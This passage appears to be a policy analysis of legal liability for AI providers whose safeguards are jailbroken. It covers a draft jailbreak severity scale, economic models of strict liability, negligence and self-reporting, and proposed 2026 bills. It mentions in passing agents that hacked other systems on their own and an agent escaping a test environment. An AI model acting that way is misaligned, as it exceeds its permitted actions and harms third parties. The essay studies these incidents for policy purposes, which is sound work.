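In a fuller draft, published in July, Anthropic adds the four scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

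In one invented bypass, a student on a popular forum posts a prompt that makes a model point out one famous flaw in old web-shop software. The prompt works the first time for anyone. In another, a team of specialists spends four months on a technique that makes the same model write new attacks on many kinds of factory control systems, which would save even top experts weeks of work. The technique takes skill and many retries to use, and the team tells only the provider about it.

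| Criterion | The student's prompt | The specialists' technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free scanners already find the flaw | The highest score |
| Breadth | Irrelevant once capability gain is zero | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Irrelevant | Low |
| Discoverability | Irrelevant | Zero while the team keeps the secret |
| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and reviewers could raise it further |

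The student's prompt matters much less than the specialists' technique, although it would attract far more attention. If someone leaked the technique, it would become more serious because its discoverability score would rise to the maximum, even though the model had not changed.

A jailbreak's score can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A law that relied on the scale would have to specify which day's score counts.

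Anthropic was still using the four criteria in September, when it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. It described a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to weaponize, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. The companies do not seem to have agreed on a final version of the criteria.

Resilient Cyber compares the draft to CVSS, the security industry's 0-to-10 score for software flaws. CVSS gave companies a common language, but its base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

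Resilient Cyber also expects outsiders to question a scale that belongs to the companies whose models it grades. They have some reason to, because Anthropic based its defense in June on capability gain, the one criterion that can reduce the whole score to zero. The criterion is still sensible, since a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But it applies only to a technique that someone has already found, and officials in June were also worried about techniques that might be found next.

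Other scales would rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of its score on how many companies and models a technique affects. A technique that works on every company's model therefore gains points from 0DIN, but it may score zero on Anthropic's scale if it unlocks only what people can easily get elsewhere.

Evaluators have to check that a claimed jailbreak is real before they can score it. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after one researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic said some of the outputs had not come from the model and the rest contained only general, public information. Real jailbreaks can make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test under two jailbreaks, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

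### What a court could measure

Under strict liability, these measurements affect only the penalty. A severity level could help a regulator set that penalty, because BIS and OFAC already consider how much harm a violation caused.

The measurements are more useful under a negligence standard. An expert could testify that a public attack bypassed a provider's biology safeguards in ten minutes, while a competitor's lasted five hours. A court could reasonably treat a gap that large as evidence of carelessness. The provider could respond with its own test records or show that the two tests were not comparable.

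Closer cases are much harder. Nobody can say that seven hours is reasonable and five is not, especially since the testers warn against comparing times from different tests. A court would do better to ask whether the provider paid outsiders to attack its model, whether well-known jailbreaks still work, and whether it left a dangerous category almost undefended.

For a safe harbor, a legislature could require a bug bounty, a period of outside testing and a deadline for fixing jailbreaks above a certain severity. It would be a poor idea to require that safeguards withstand a minimum number of hours of testing before anyone finds a universal jailbreak, because the result would depend on who did the testing.

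Under a knowledge standard, a severity rating could matter a great deal because it records that the provider knew about a particular jailbreak by a certain date and how dangerous the provider thought it was.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can easily remove its trained refusals and turn off any classifiers. The developer also cannot fix weaknesses in copies on other people's computers. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

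A developer can still take some care before release by leaving certain harmful material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is not yet clear how precisely or how well it works.

A negligence standard for downloadable models would therefore have to focus on what the developer did before publication: what it trained the model on, whether it tested the model with the refusals removed, and whether it should have published the weights. A duty to monitor users or fix jailbreaks would make little sense for copies the developer cannot reach.

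Downloadable models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. The Institute expects strong safeguards to delay the spread of dangerous abilities but not to stop it permanently. The delay gives defenders time to prepare. A jailbreak that gives attackers a serious advantage today could fall to CJS-0 once anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

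## Which standard gives a provider most reason to invest in robustness?

Economists have compared liability standards mostly for road accidents, pollution and corporate crime, but much of what they found applies to AI safeguards. Strict liability gives a provider a strong reason to prevent bypasses if regulators catch most of them and set fines close to the harm done. When regulators miss many bypasses, a well-chosen negligence standard can work better than strict liability. Strict liability can also discourage a provider from looking for its own failures, so a regulator who wants to learn about bypasses needs separate rules on monitoring and reporting.

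In the usual model, the aim is to minimize x + p(x)H, where x is the provider's annual spending on safeguards, p(x) is the expected number of bypasses at that level of spending, and H is the harm each bypass does to other people. Spending more lowers p(x), but each additional dollar usually lowers it by less. The provider should stop when another dollar of safeguards would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

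### One provider, four budgets

Suppose a provider can spend nothing, $2 million, $5 million or $12 million a year on safeguards, and each bypass does $1.5 million of harm. The regulator finds 60% of bypasses and fines the provider $1.5 million for each. The last three columns show the provider's own costs, which are its spending plus expected fines. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and bold marks the cheapest choice in each column.

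| Spending | Bypasses | Harm | Spending plus harm | Provider's cost: strict liability | Provider's cost: negligence, due care at $5m | Provider's cost: safe harbor at $2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | **5.6** | 5.6 | **2** |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | **6.5** | 5.9 | **5** | 5 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 12 | 12 |

Society does best if the provider spends $5 million. If the regulator caught every bypass, a strictly liable provider's costs would match the "spending plus harm" column, so it would choose $5 million without being told to. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) proves the general result that someone who pays for all the harm they cause will weigh it against the cost of precautions just as society would.

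If 60% of bypasses are detected, though, the provider expects to pay $0.9 million per bypass. Raising safeguard spending from $2 million to $5 million would cost $3 million and save $2.7 million in expected fines, so the provider stays at $2 million.

Under negligence, the same move saves $3.6 million, more than the $3 million it costs, because a provider that takes due care pays nothing even for the bypass that still gets through. In this example, the regulator must catch more than half of all bypasses to keep the provider spending $5 million under negligence, and more than two-thirds under strict liability.

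If a regulator misses some bypasses, it can preserve the provider's incentive under strict liability by raising the fine for those it catches. Suppose each bypass does $1.5 million of harm and the regulator catches 60% of them. It should divide the harm by 0.6 and fine the provider $2.5 million for each bypass it catches. The provider then expects to pay $1.5 million per bypass, as if the regulator had caught them all and fined it for the harm. But the regulator has to know what share it misses, and nobody knows that for jailbreaks. Export and sanctions fines also fit this formula poorly because they ordinarily depend on the price of the transaction, which may have little to do with the harm.

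A safe harbor leads the provider to spend only what the listed procedures require. If those procedures cost $2 million, the provider has no legal reason to spend another $3 million, even if it knows that this would prevent $4.5 million of harm. If they cost $5 million and work equally well, the safe harbor produces the same result as a good negligence standard, with less uncertainty for the provider. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) warns against a looser version of this rule, arguing that countries should not exempt companies from liability just because they have adopted a compliance program that looks effective.

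In this example, a pure knowledge standard gives a provider the least reason to invest in robustness. A provider that learns of no bypasses pays nothing unless it was willfully blind, so its cheapest plan is to spend nothing on safeguards.

### Getting due care wrong

Negligence did well in the table because the court knew $5 million was the right amount. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites a common but debated test for negligence, P × L > B. On the usual reading, a defendant is negligent if the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the burden of a precaution that would have prevented it. A provider that stops at $2 million is negligent, because going to $5 million would cost another $3 million and prevent $4.5 million of harm. Stopping at $5 million is reasonable, because going to $12 million would cost another $7 million and prevent only $0.3 million of harm.

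Testers can supply only rough figures for this calculation, whereas under strict liability the court needs to know only the harm and the chance of detection. Partly for this reason, Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), a study of corporate liability for employees' wrongdoing, favors strict liability for most preventive measures. The company knows its own technology better than a judge does, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

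A court can also set the standard of care too high. If due care requires spending $12 million, the provider won't comply, because paying the expected fines is cheaper. Shavell notes that a defendant in this position is in effect strictly liable. With 60% detection, the provider therefore goes back to spending $2 million, so the stricter standard results in four bypasses instead of one.

Random mistakes by courts also weaken the incentive to invest, and here lenient mistakes weaken it more than harsh ones. If courts wrongly approve the $2 million safeguards more than one time in six, the provider will choose those. But if courts err only by condemning providers that spent $5 million, the provider will still take due care unless they do so more than about two times in three.

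*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that a developer should be able to blame the user for a jailbreak only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. This test would be easier for courts to apply, because a judge would examine the attack instead of estimating how spending on robustness affects the number of bypasses.

The cost of safeguards also includes the value users lose when harmless requests are blocked. Suppose the $2 million safeguards block harmless requests worth $0.2 million to users, and the $5 million safeguards block harmless requests worth $2 million. Society's total cost is now $8.2 million with the cheaper safeguards and $8.5 million with the more expensive ones, so the cheaper ones are better.

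A strictly liable provider that pays for all the harm would still choose the $5 million safeguards unless the extra blocking cost it more than $1.5 million in lost profit. The provider pays for the harm caused by answering requests it should have refused, but it bears only part of the loss from blocking harmless ones. A court setting due care can count users' losses too, but it needs evidence of them, and a programmer whose harmless request was blocked is unlikely to take part in the case.

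### How widely to release a model

The example so far holds the number of users fixed. Shavell's main criticism of negligence is that it controls how carefully people act but not how often. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under a negligence standard they don't pay for those accidents, so they will drive "on a mere whim" even when the trip's risk to others outweighs its value to them.

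Shavell writes social welfare as a(x, y) − y·l(x), where x is the care taken, y is the amount of activity, such as miles driven, a(x, y) is the benefit to the person engaging in the activity, and l(x) is the expected harm per unit of activity. Under strict liability, that person receives the benefit and pays for the harm. Under negligence, someone who takes due care does not pay for the harm and will increase y until more activity brings no further benefit.

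For an AI provider, y could be the number of users or the number of countries it serves. Suppose the provider with $5 million of safeguards could launch a free version that would add $1 million in profit and one more bypass a year. A negligence standard gives it no reason to forgo the launch. Under strict liability with full fines, it would not launch the free version, because it would expect to pay $1.5 million for the extra bypass, more than the added profit.

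Strict liability leads a provider to make the right decision about whether to offer a service only if the provider's profit roughly reflects the service's value. A free chatbot may benefit its users far more than it earns, so a fine for every bypass could keep a worthwhile product off the market. The same gap between profit and value can also lead to over-blocking. It weakens the case for strict liability more for AI than for driving, because drivers receive most of the benefit of driving themselves.

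A government that prefers negligence could still limit excessive activity by requiring more care or taxing the activity. Shavell shows that the best due-care level is generally higher than it would be if courts could control activity directly, because extra care makes the activity both safer and less attractive.

American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both very dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) considers the uncommonness requirement a mistake with perverse results, and discusses common dangerous activities for which strict liability would be desirable. The argument matters for AI because a widely used chatbot would not meet that requirement, even though its popularity gives more people the chance to find a bypass.

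Shavell also proves that when both injurers and victims can prevent accidents, no ordinary liability rule gives both the right incentives. Each would have to bear the whole loss, but damages only move it from one to the other. Fines can avoid this problem. If a jailbroken model helps a thief break into a bank and the government fines the provider, the provider pays for the harm while the bank still bears its loss. Both then have reason to invest in security, unless the bank recovers its loss from the provider or an insurer.

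A provider may respond to liability by raising prices. Shavell sees this as part of how strict liability works, because customers who pay for the risk will buy less of a risky service. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) identifies two limits on how much liability improves safeguards. In the paper's model, making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but also lowers profits, leaving companies less money to invest. The provider may also pass the whole cost to businesses that build products on its AI model, so that fees rise and safety investment stays the same.

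### Providers that cannot pay

A fine deters a company only up to what the company owns. Suppose a provider has $6 million, the regulator fines every bypass, and the fines total exactly what was expected. Under strict liability, every budget the provider can afford leaves it with nothing. If it spends nothing, it owes $15 million. If it spends $2 million, it has $4 million left and owes $6 million. If it spends $5 million, it has $1 million left and owes $1.5 million.

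Under a negligence standard, the same provider can avoid liability by spending $5 million on due care, and keep its remaining $1 million. Negligence therefore gives it a reason to invest that strict liability doesn't. Arlen and Kraakman accept that this is one situation where a duty to take care may work better.

Large providers can easily pay ordinary fines, but even they could not cover the harm from an engineered pandemic. The threat of a fine, however large, would not give them enough reason to prevent such a disaster, so the government would have to check their safeguards beforehand.

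*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce it, exempting one from liability encourages that party to underinvest. For example, a startup that builds a chemistry assistant on a large provider's model can check its customers' identities, while the provider can strengthen the model's refusals. Making only the startup liable would cost the provider little and might not deter a startup that has little to lose.

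### The trouble with looking

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two kinds of precautions. Preventive measures make misconduct harder without changing the chance that the authorities detect it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. For an AI provider, a classifier that blocks a dangerous request is mostly prevention, while keeping logs, reading alerts and testing for bypasses that have already happened are mostly policing.

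Strict liability can discourage policing because a company that looks harder for violations may pay for more of them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) named the problem, and the later article illustrates it with a company deciding whether to monitor its staff. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the government has a one-in-five chance of catching each. If the fine for each violation is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, only three employees do so, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring.

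Monitoring prevents two violations but leaves the company worse off, because it faces 1.5F in fines with monitoring and F without it. Raising the fine F widens that gap and gives the company more reason to avoid monitoring.

The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring had left only one employee breaking the law, the company would have expected to pay half of F and might have monitored. Arlen and Kraakman show that even then, the fine that produces the right amount of policing is higher than the one that produces the right amount of prevention, so a single fixed fine can't produce both.

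Monitoring probably deters fewer jailbreakers than employees, because employees risk their jobs and sometimes prison, whereas a jailbreaker often risks only an account and may be able to open another. But an AI provider that reads its logs can also repair the weakness it finds, which stops later users whether or not they fear being caught. Strict liability is likely to discourage monitoring least where repairs are quick and stop many attacks at once.

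The raised fine in the earlier example has the same weakness, because it assumed that the regulator would always catch 60% of bypasses. Suppose the provider starts deleting its logs after a day and the share falls to 30%. At $2.5 million per detected bypass, the provider's total cost, including fines, is now $5.75 million if it spends $5 million on safeguards and $5 million if it spends $2 million. Its cheapest option before the deletion cost $6.5 million, so deleting the logs saves it $1.5 million and removes its reason to buy the better safeguards.

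*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), a study of environmental audits, lists subpoenas, disgruntled employees and unmarked envelopes as ways that records can reach a regulator. It also describes well-publicized cases in the 1990s in which companies investigated practices that everyone had thought harmless, found illegal pollution, reported it to regulators and received large fines.

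A negligence standard can also discourage record-keeping. *Operational Agency* argues that once an AI company has safety logs and risk assessments, it has a duty to act on them, and notes that courts admit internal safety reports as evidence of what a company knew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports signs from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and predicts the same in AI. A provider's lawyer might reasonably prefer that staff not document known weaknesses in a safeguard such as a biology classifier.

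A duty to monitor works better if the company is liable for the failure to monitor itself. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay that fine. A company that monitors properly pays for the monitoring but owes no fine, however many violations it finds, so it chooses to monitor.

This solution requires someone to define proper monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman point out that courts can assess equipment, such as a camera, more easily than the diligence of the person watching the screen. Similarly, a regulator could readily check whether an AI provider keeps its logs for a year, but would have more trouble judging whether an employee read the 300th alert of the day carefully.

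For the widest range of cases, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed system in which the law sets high fines and reduces them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that does all three still pays a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. The duties give it a reason to look for violations, and the remaining fine gives it a reason to prevent them and to avoid doing too much of a dangerous activity. The US sentencing guidelines for companies, in force since 1991, have roughly this form, but Arlen and Kraakman thought they still failed to create the right incentives to monitor and report.

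### When reporting pays

Suppose a provider finds a bypass that would normally bring a fine of F. If it reports the bypass, the regulator halves the fine. If it hides the bypass, the regulator finds out with probability q and fines it kF. Hiding costs qkF on average and reporting costs F/2, so reporting is cheaper when q > 1/(2k).

If the regulator doesn't punish concealment, k is 1 and reporting pays only if the provider thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%. That threshold falls to 25% if concealment doubles the fine, and to 10% if concealment multiplies it by five.

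Most companies that report export violations receive a letter and pay nothing. If n is the share of reports that end without a penalty, reporting costs (1 − n)F/2 on average and the threshold becomes (1 − n)/(2k). With n at 90% and k at 2, reporting is cheaper on average than hiding the violation once the chance of discovery exceeds 2.5%. This assumes that a company caught hiding a violation is always penalized. If the regulator also lets most of those companies off, the threshold rises.

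Reporting has costs besides the fine. Suppose F is $240,000, k is 2 and n is 99%, but reporting adds $100,000 in legal fees. The threshold rises from 0.25% to about 21%, so the legal fees matter far more than the fine. Given what happened in June 2026, a provider might also fear that reporting will cut it off from its foreign customers, a loss that no discount on a fine would make up for.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows why a government should want to let violators report themselves and pay a lower fine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have broken a rule, and the regulator inspects each company with a probability of 10% and fines violators $5 million. Each violator's expected fine is $500,000. If the regulator accepts $500,000 from any violator that reports itself, violators lose nothing on average by reporting, and breaking the rule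 is no more attractive than before. If all 200 violators report, the regulator needs to inspect only 10% of the other 800 companies, which reduces the number of inspections from 100 to 80. Companies that report also know what they will pay, which benefits them if they dislike risk.

This works only if the regulator keeps inspecting. Without a real chance of discovery, a violator has no penalty to fear, so no discount could make reporting worthwhile. The model also assumes that violators know what they have done, as Pfaff and Sanchirico point out. That assumption is reasonable for a company that dumped a barrel of waste in a river, but an AI provider often has to search its logs to discover a jailbreak. A reward for reporting doesn't fully solve the problem if the provider would rather not search.

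A generous discount for reporting bypasses can also weaken prevention. In the earlier example, suppose the provider reports every bypass and pays half of $1.5 million each time. Spending $2 million on safeguards brings its total cost to $5 million, while spending $5 million brings it to $5.75 million, so it chooses the cheaper safeguards. If 99% of reports end without a penalty, it expects to pay only $7,500 per bypass and has no financial reason to spend anything on safeguards.

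The regulator could avoid this by discounting from a higher starting point. If F is $3 million, a provider that reports pays $1.5 million, which equals the harm and leads it to spend $5 million. The expected fine for concealment must then exceed $1.5 million. If the regulator has only a 5% chance of discovering a hidden bypass, k must exceed 10, so the fine would be more than $30 million for hiding $1.5 million of harm. Few regulators would be comfortable with that ratio. *Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012) argues more generally that governments can't impose unlimited fines, so effective deterrence also requires a better chance of detection.

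Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks US criminal law is already too generous to companies, with "more carrots than sticks", because judges give large credits for compliance plans that failed. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* presents a model in which a moderate reduction in sanctions can deter less than either a small or a large one. But participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought safe harbors could help reveal risks early enough for someone to act. Both sides could be right, since reducing sanctions can both increase reporting and reduce prevention.

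### Evidence from pollution law

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in American environmental law, where companies also hold most of the evidence of their own violations. Their results are the best available guide, though a chemical leak is easier to define and measure than a jailbreak.

Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied state laws that make polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Only some states imposed strict liability, and some changed their rules over time. An earlier version, Alberini and Austin (1999), tracked unintended releases of pollution in each state from 1987 to 1995. The researchers found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe.

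That finding holds only when the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution influenced which laws the states adopted, according to Austin and Alberini (2001). A state with many toxic spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability, which could make the law look as if it caused the spills. Correcting for this is sensible, but the result then depends partly on how well the researchers modeled the states' decisions.

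Small companies, by contrast, were associated with more releases in strict-liability states, possibly because they had specialized in risky work that larger companies no longer wanted. A small company has less to lose, so it can do dangerous work more cheaply than a company that would have to pay for the damage. If AI regulators impose heavy penalties for bypasses, they should watch for large providers that leave risky services to thinly funded partners.

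Evidence on self-reporting comes mainly from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995, waived the entire punitive part of a fine if a company found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. A company that found the violation some other way got a 75% reduction in that part. The EPA could still recover what the company had gained by breaking the rule, and the policy excluded repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

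By October 1999 about 670 organizations had used the policy, which the EPA considered a success. To see what these organizations were reporting, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases under the policy, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 12,000 ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17% of those the EPA found itself. The EPA's proposed fines, before any discount, also suggested that the self-reported violations were less serious.

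The telephone company GTE, for example, accounted for 511 of 600 violations that the EPA highlighted in a 1998 newsletter, all for failing to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Local firefighters may well want to know about those batteries, but the EPA didn't need a new policy mainly to learn about them.

The exclusion of seriously harmful violations explains part of the gap. Still, the study suggests that a regulator shouldn't judge a disclosure program by the number of reports it receives. An AI provider could report hundreds of trivial jailbreaks and withhold the one that revealed how to culture a dangerous virus.

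Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Its review of earlier research found that companies were most likely to come forward when they feared getting caught. Facilities disclosed more often after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. The formula predicts this, since each of these raises the company's estimate of q.

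*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that, among facilities with clean records, those that disclosed and committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators paid less attention to them. Facilities with a history of violations showed no such improvement, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) concluded that companies that disclosed and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance.

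Companies chose whether to take part, so some of the improvement may be due to the kind of company that volunteers. Toffel and Short note that most studies of other self-regulation programs found little measurable benefit. They think disclosure may be a better sign of good intentions because a company has to admit that it broke the law.

If the same pattern holds for AI, a regulator could safely reduce its checks on a provider that reports its bypasses and has a good record. It would have much less reason to trust one that starts reporting only after several embarrassing failures.

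## What rules have been proposed, and what do critics say?

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration and several of its critics in Congress agreed that AI companies should pay when their products do damage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would achieve this better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether existing law requires AI companies to secure their models against contributing to harm.

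Most of the recent proposals respond to agents that hacked other systems on their own, as OpenAI's did in July. A bypass also involves a user who deliberately broke the provider's rules, and some of the proposals work much less well in that case. Any federal bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to start again.

### Treating AI like dynamite

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability by analogy with blasting. A company that blasts a tunnel is liable for damage from debris even if it was careful, because careful blasting still sometimes throws debris where nobody expected it. AI companies similarly say they expect their safeguards to fail occasionally. Porcaro would let a victim recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the person using it. Juries would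 no longer have to determine from the latest research what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

That last advantage is real, because testers find it hard to compare safeguards. But Porcaro's main example, the July attack, is a poor argument for strict liability. OpenAI ran a capable model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to notice what the model had done, which a jury could call careless without reading any research.

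Porcaro concedes that courts have built this doctrine on physical harm, while most hacking causes financial loss or exposes data. Courts also usually reserve it for uncommon activities, and chatbot use is common. The deliberate crime is a further obstacle in bypass cases, because it is unclear whether a blasting company is strictly liable when a thief steals its dynamite and blows up a bank. A statute could remove all of these obstacles, and Porcaro thinks state legislatures are well placed to pass one.

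Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a narrower proposal to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He would impose strict liability only for serious physical injury or death tied to an AI-related cyberattack, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. This fits the traditional doctrine better, but it would not cover financial losses, such as when a jailbreak helps a criminal empty a pension fund.

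*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, makes the most ambitious proposal, combining strict liability with punitive damages. Because no company could pay for a catastrophe after it happened, Weil would use punitive damages to charge companies for that risk earlier, in smaller cases where something similar went wrong.

Suppose a jailbroken model helps an amateur grow a pathogen, a few people fall ill, and their losses come to $10 million. Experts testify that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion epidemic, an expected harm of $100 million. Such an epidemic would bankrupt the company, so victims could not collect the $1 trillion. Under Weil's approach, the court could add $100 million in punitive damages to the $10 million. A company that expects such awards has a reason to prevent the epidemic.

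The reasoning is sound, but the 1 in 10,000 estimate is close to a guess. If the jury believed an expert who said 1 in 1,000, the punitive award would be $1 billion. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Even the smaller award here is ten times the ordinary damages. The idea might suit a regulator better than a jury, since a regulator could publish one estimate for each kind of failure and apply it to every company.

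Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability was gaining support by October. Kahn compares it to the rule that a tiger's owner pays for any harm the tiger does, but warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

The most serious of these objections concerns open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights would owe damages for jailbreaks it cannot detect or stop, for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Few companies would publish on those terms. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the developer chose to give up control, and that if a model is too dangerous to insure, perhaps it should not be published. That reply works for a model that could help start an epidemic, but it is much weaker for an ordinary one, since most of the benefit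 of an open model goes to people who never pay its developer.

A less obvious effect of strict liability is that providers could drop some of their customers. If the provider in the earlier chemistry-assistant example had to pay for every jailbreak of the startup's product, it might cut off the startup and sell its own chemistry assistant, whose users it could at least monitor.

### A Senate bill that is less strict than it sounds

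At the September 30 hearing, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill. But LaCasse describes only plans to introduce it, and the senators' own release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced," so the bill's wording may still change.

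The most detailed account is a Chinese-language one, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It covers two groups:

- Operators, who run an agent, would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

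In practice the bill would create a negligence standard with criminal penalties, not strict liability. Murphy said that executives might go to prison. Hawley spoke of "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but the test for developers that 葉 describes is easier for a prosecutor to meet than recklessness. The knowledge requirement would hardly protect a leading developer, because these companies publish reports on how well their models hack, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

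The bill would not cover several kinds of bypass. Amazon's researchers did not break into anyone's computer when they jailbroke Fable 5, so there was no hacking damage to pay for. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent doesn't involve hacking either. The bill would matter most when a criminal jailbreaks an AI agent and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, in which case the developer would have to defend its safeguards.

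Some lawyers doubt that the hacking law is the right place for such a rule. Prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no employee at OpenAI told its agents to break into anything. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under the present statute. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. The statute also expressly bars civil suits over negligent software design, so Congress would have to change that provision too if it wants victims to be able to sue developers for weak safeguards.

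Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know. This argument is persuasive when an agent escapes the same kind of test environment for the third time. But it is too broad for jailbreaks, because it would make every provider a knowing offender the second time someone jailbroke its model, however good its safeguards were.

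Two other bills would help injured people sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the day Trahan released her draft, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

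Product liability is strict when one toy car leaves the factory with a broken wheel. When the complaint is about the design of every car, American courts usually ask whether a safer design was feasible. A weak safeguard is a design problem, so a victim would have to show that the provider could have used a better one at a reasonable cost, which is very close to proving negligence.

### Negligence, with some help for the victim

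The fullest defense of a negligence standard is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale and is one of van der Merwe's co-authors. He notes that most legal scholars who have written about AI liability prefer some other rule. He thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better because it is flexible and takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A court applying it can consider the programmers who lose help when a provider blocks too much.

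Negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial or emotional harm. One of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes would allow compensation when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, for example by defrauding someone.

Ramakrishnan's other proposed change is a "malfunction doctrine" for AI, similar to the one American courts apply to defective products. When a nearly new car's brakes fail for no apparent reason, courts may let the jury infer a defect, even if the wreck is too badly burned for anyone to find the broken part. Under the proposal, if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect, the victim could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still win by showing the jury the care it had taken. The proposal would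 help victims less than European privacy law does, because the GDPR makes the company prove that its security was good enough.

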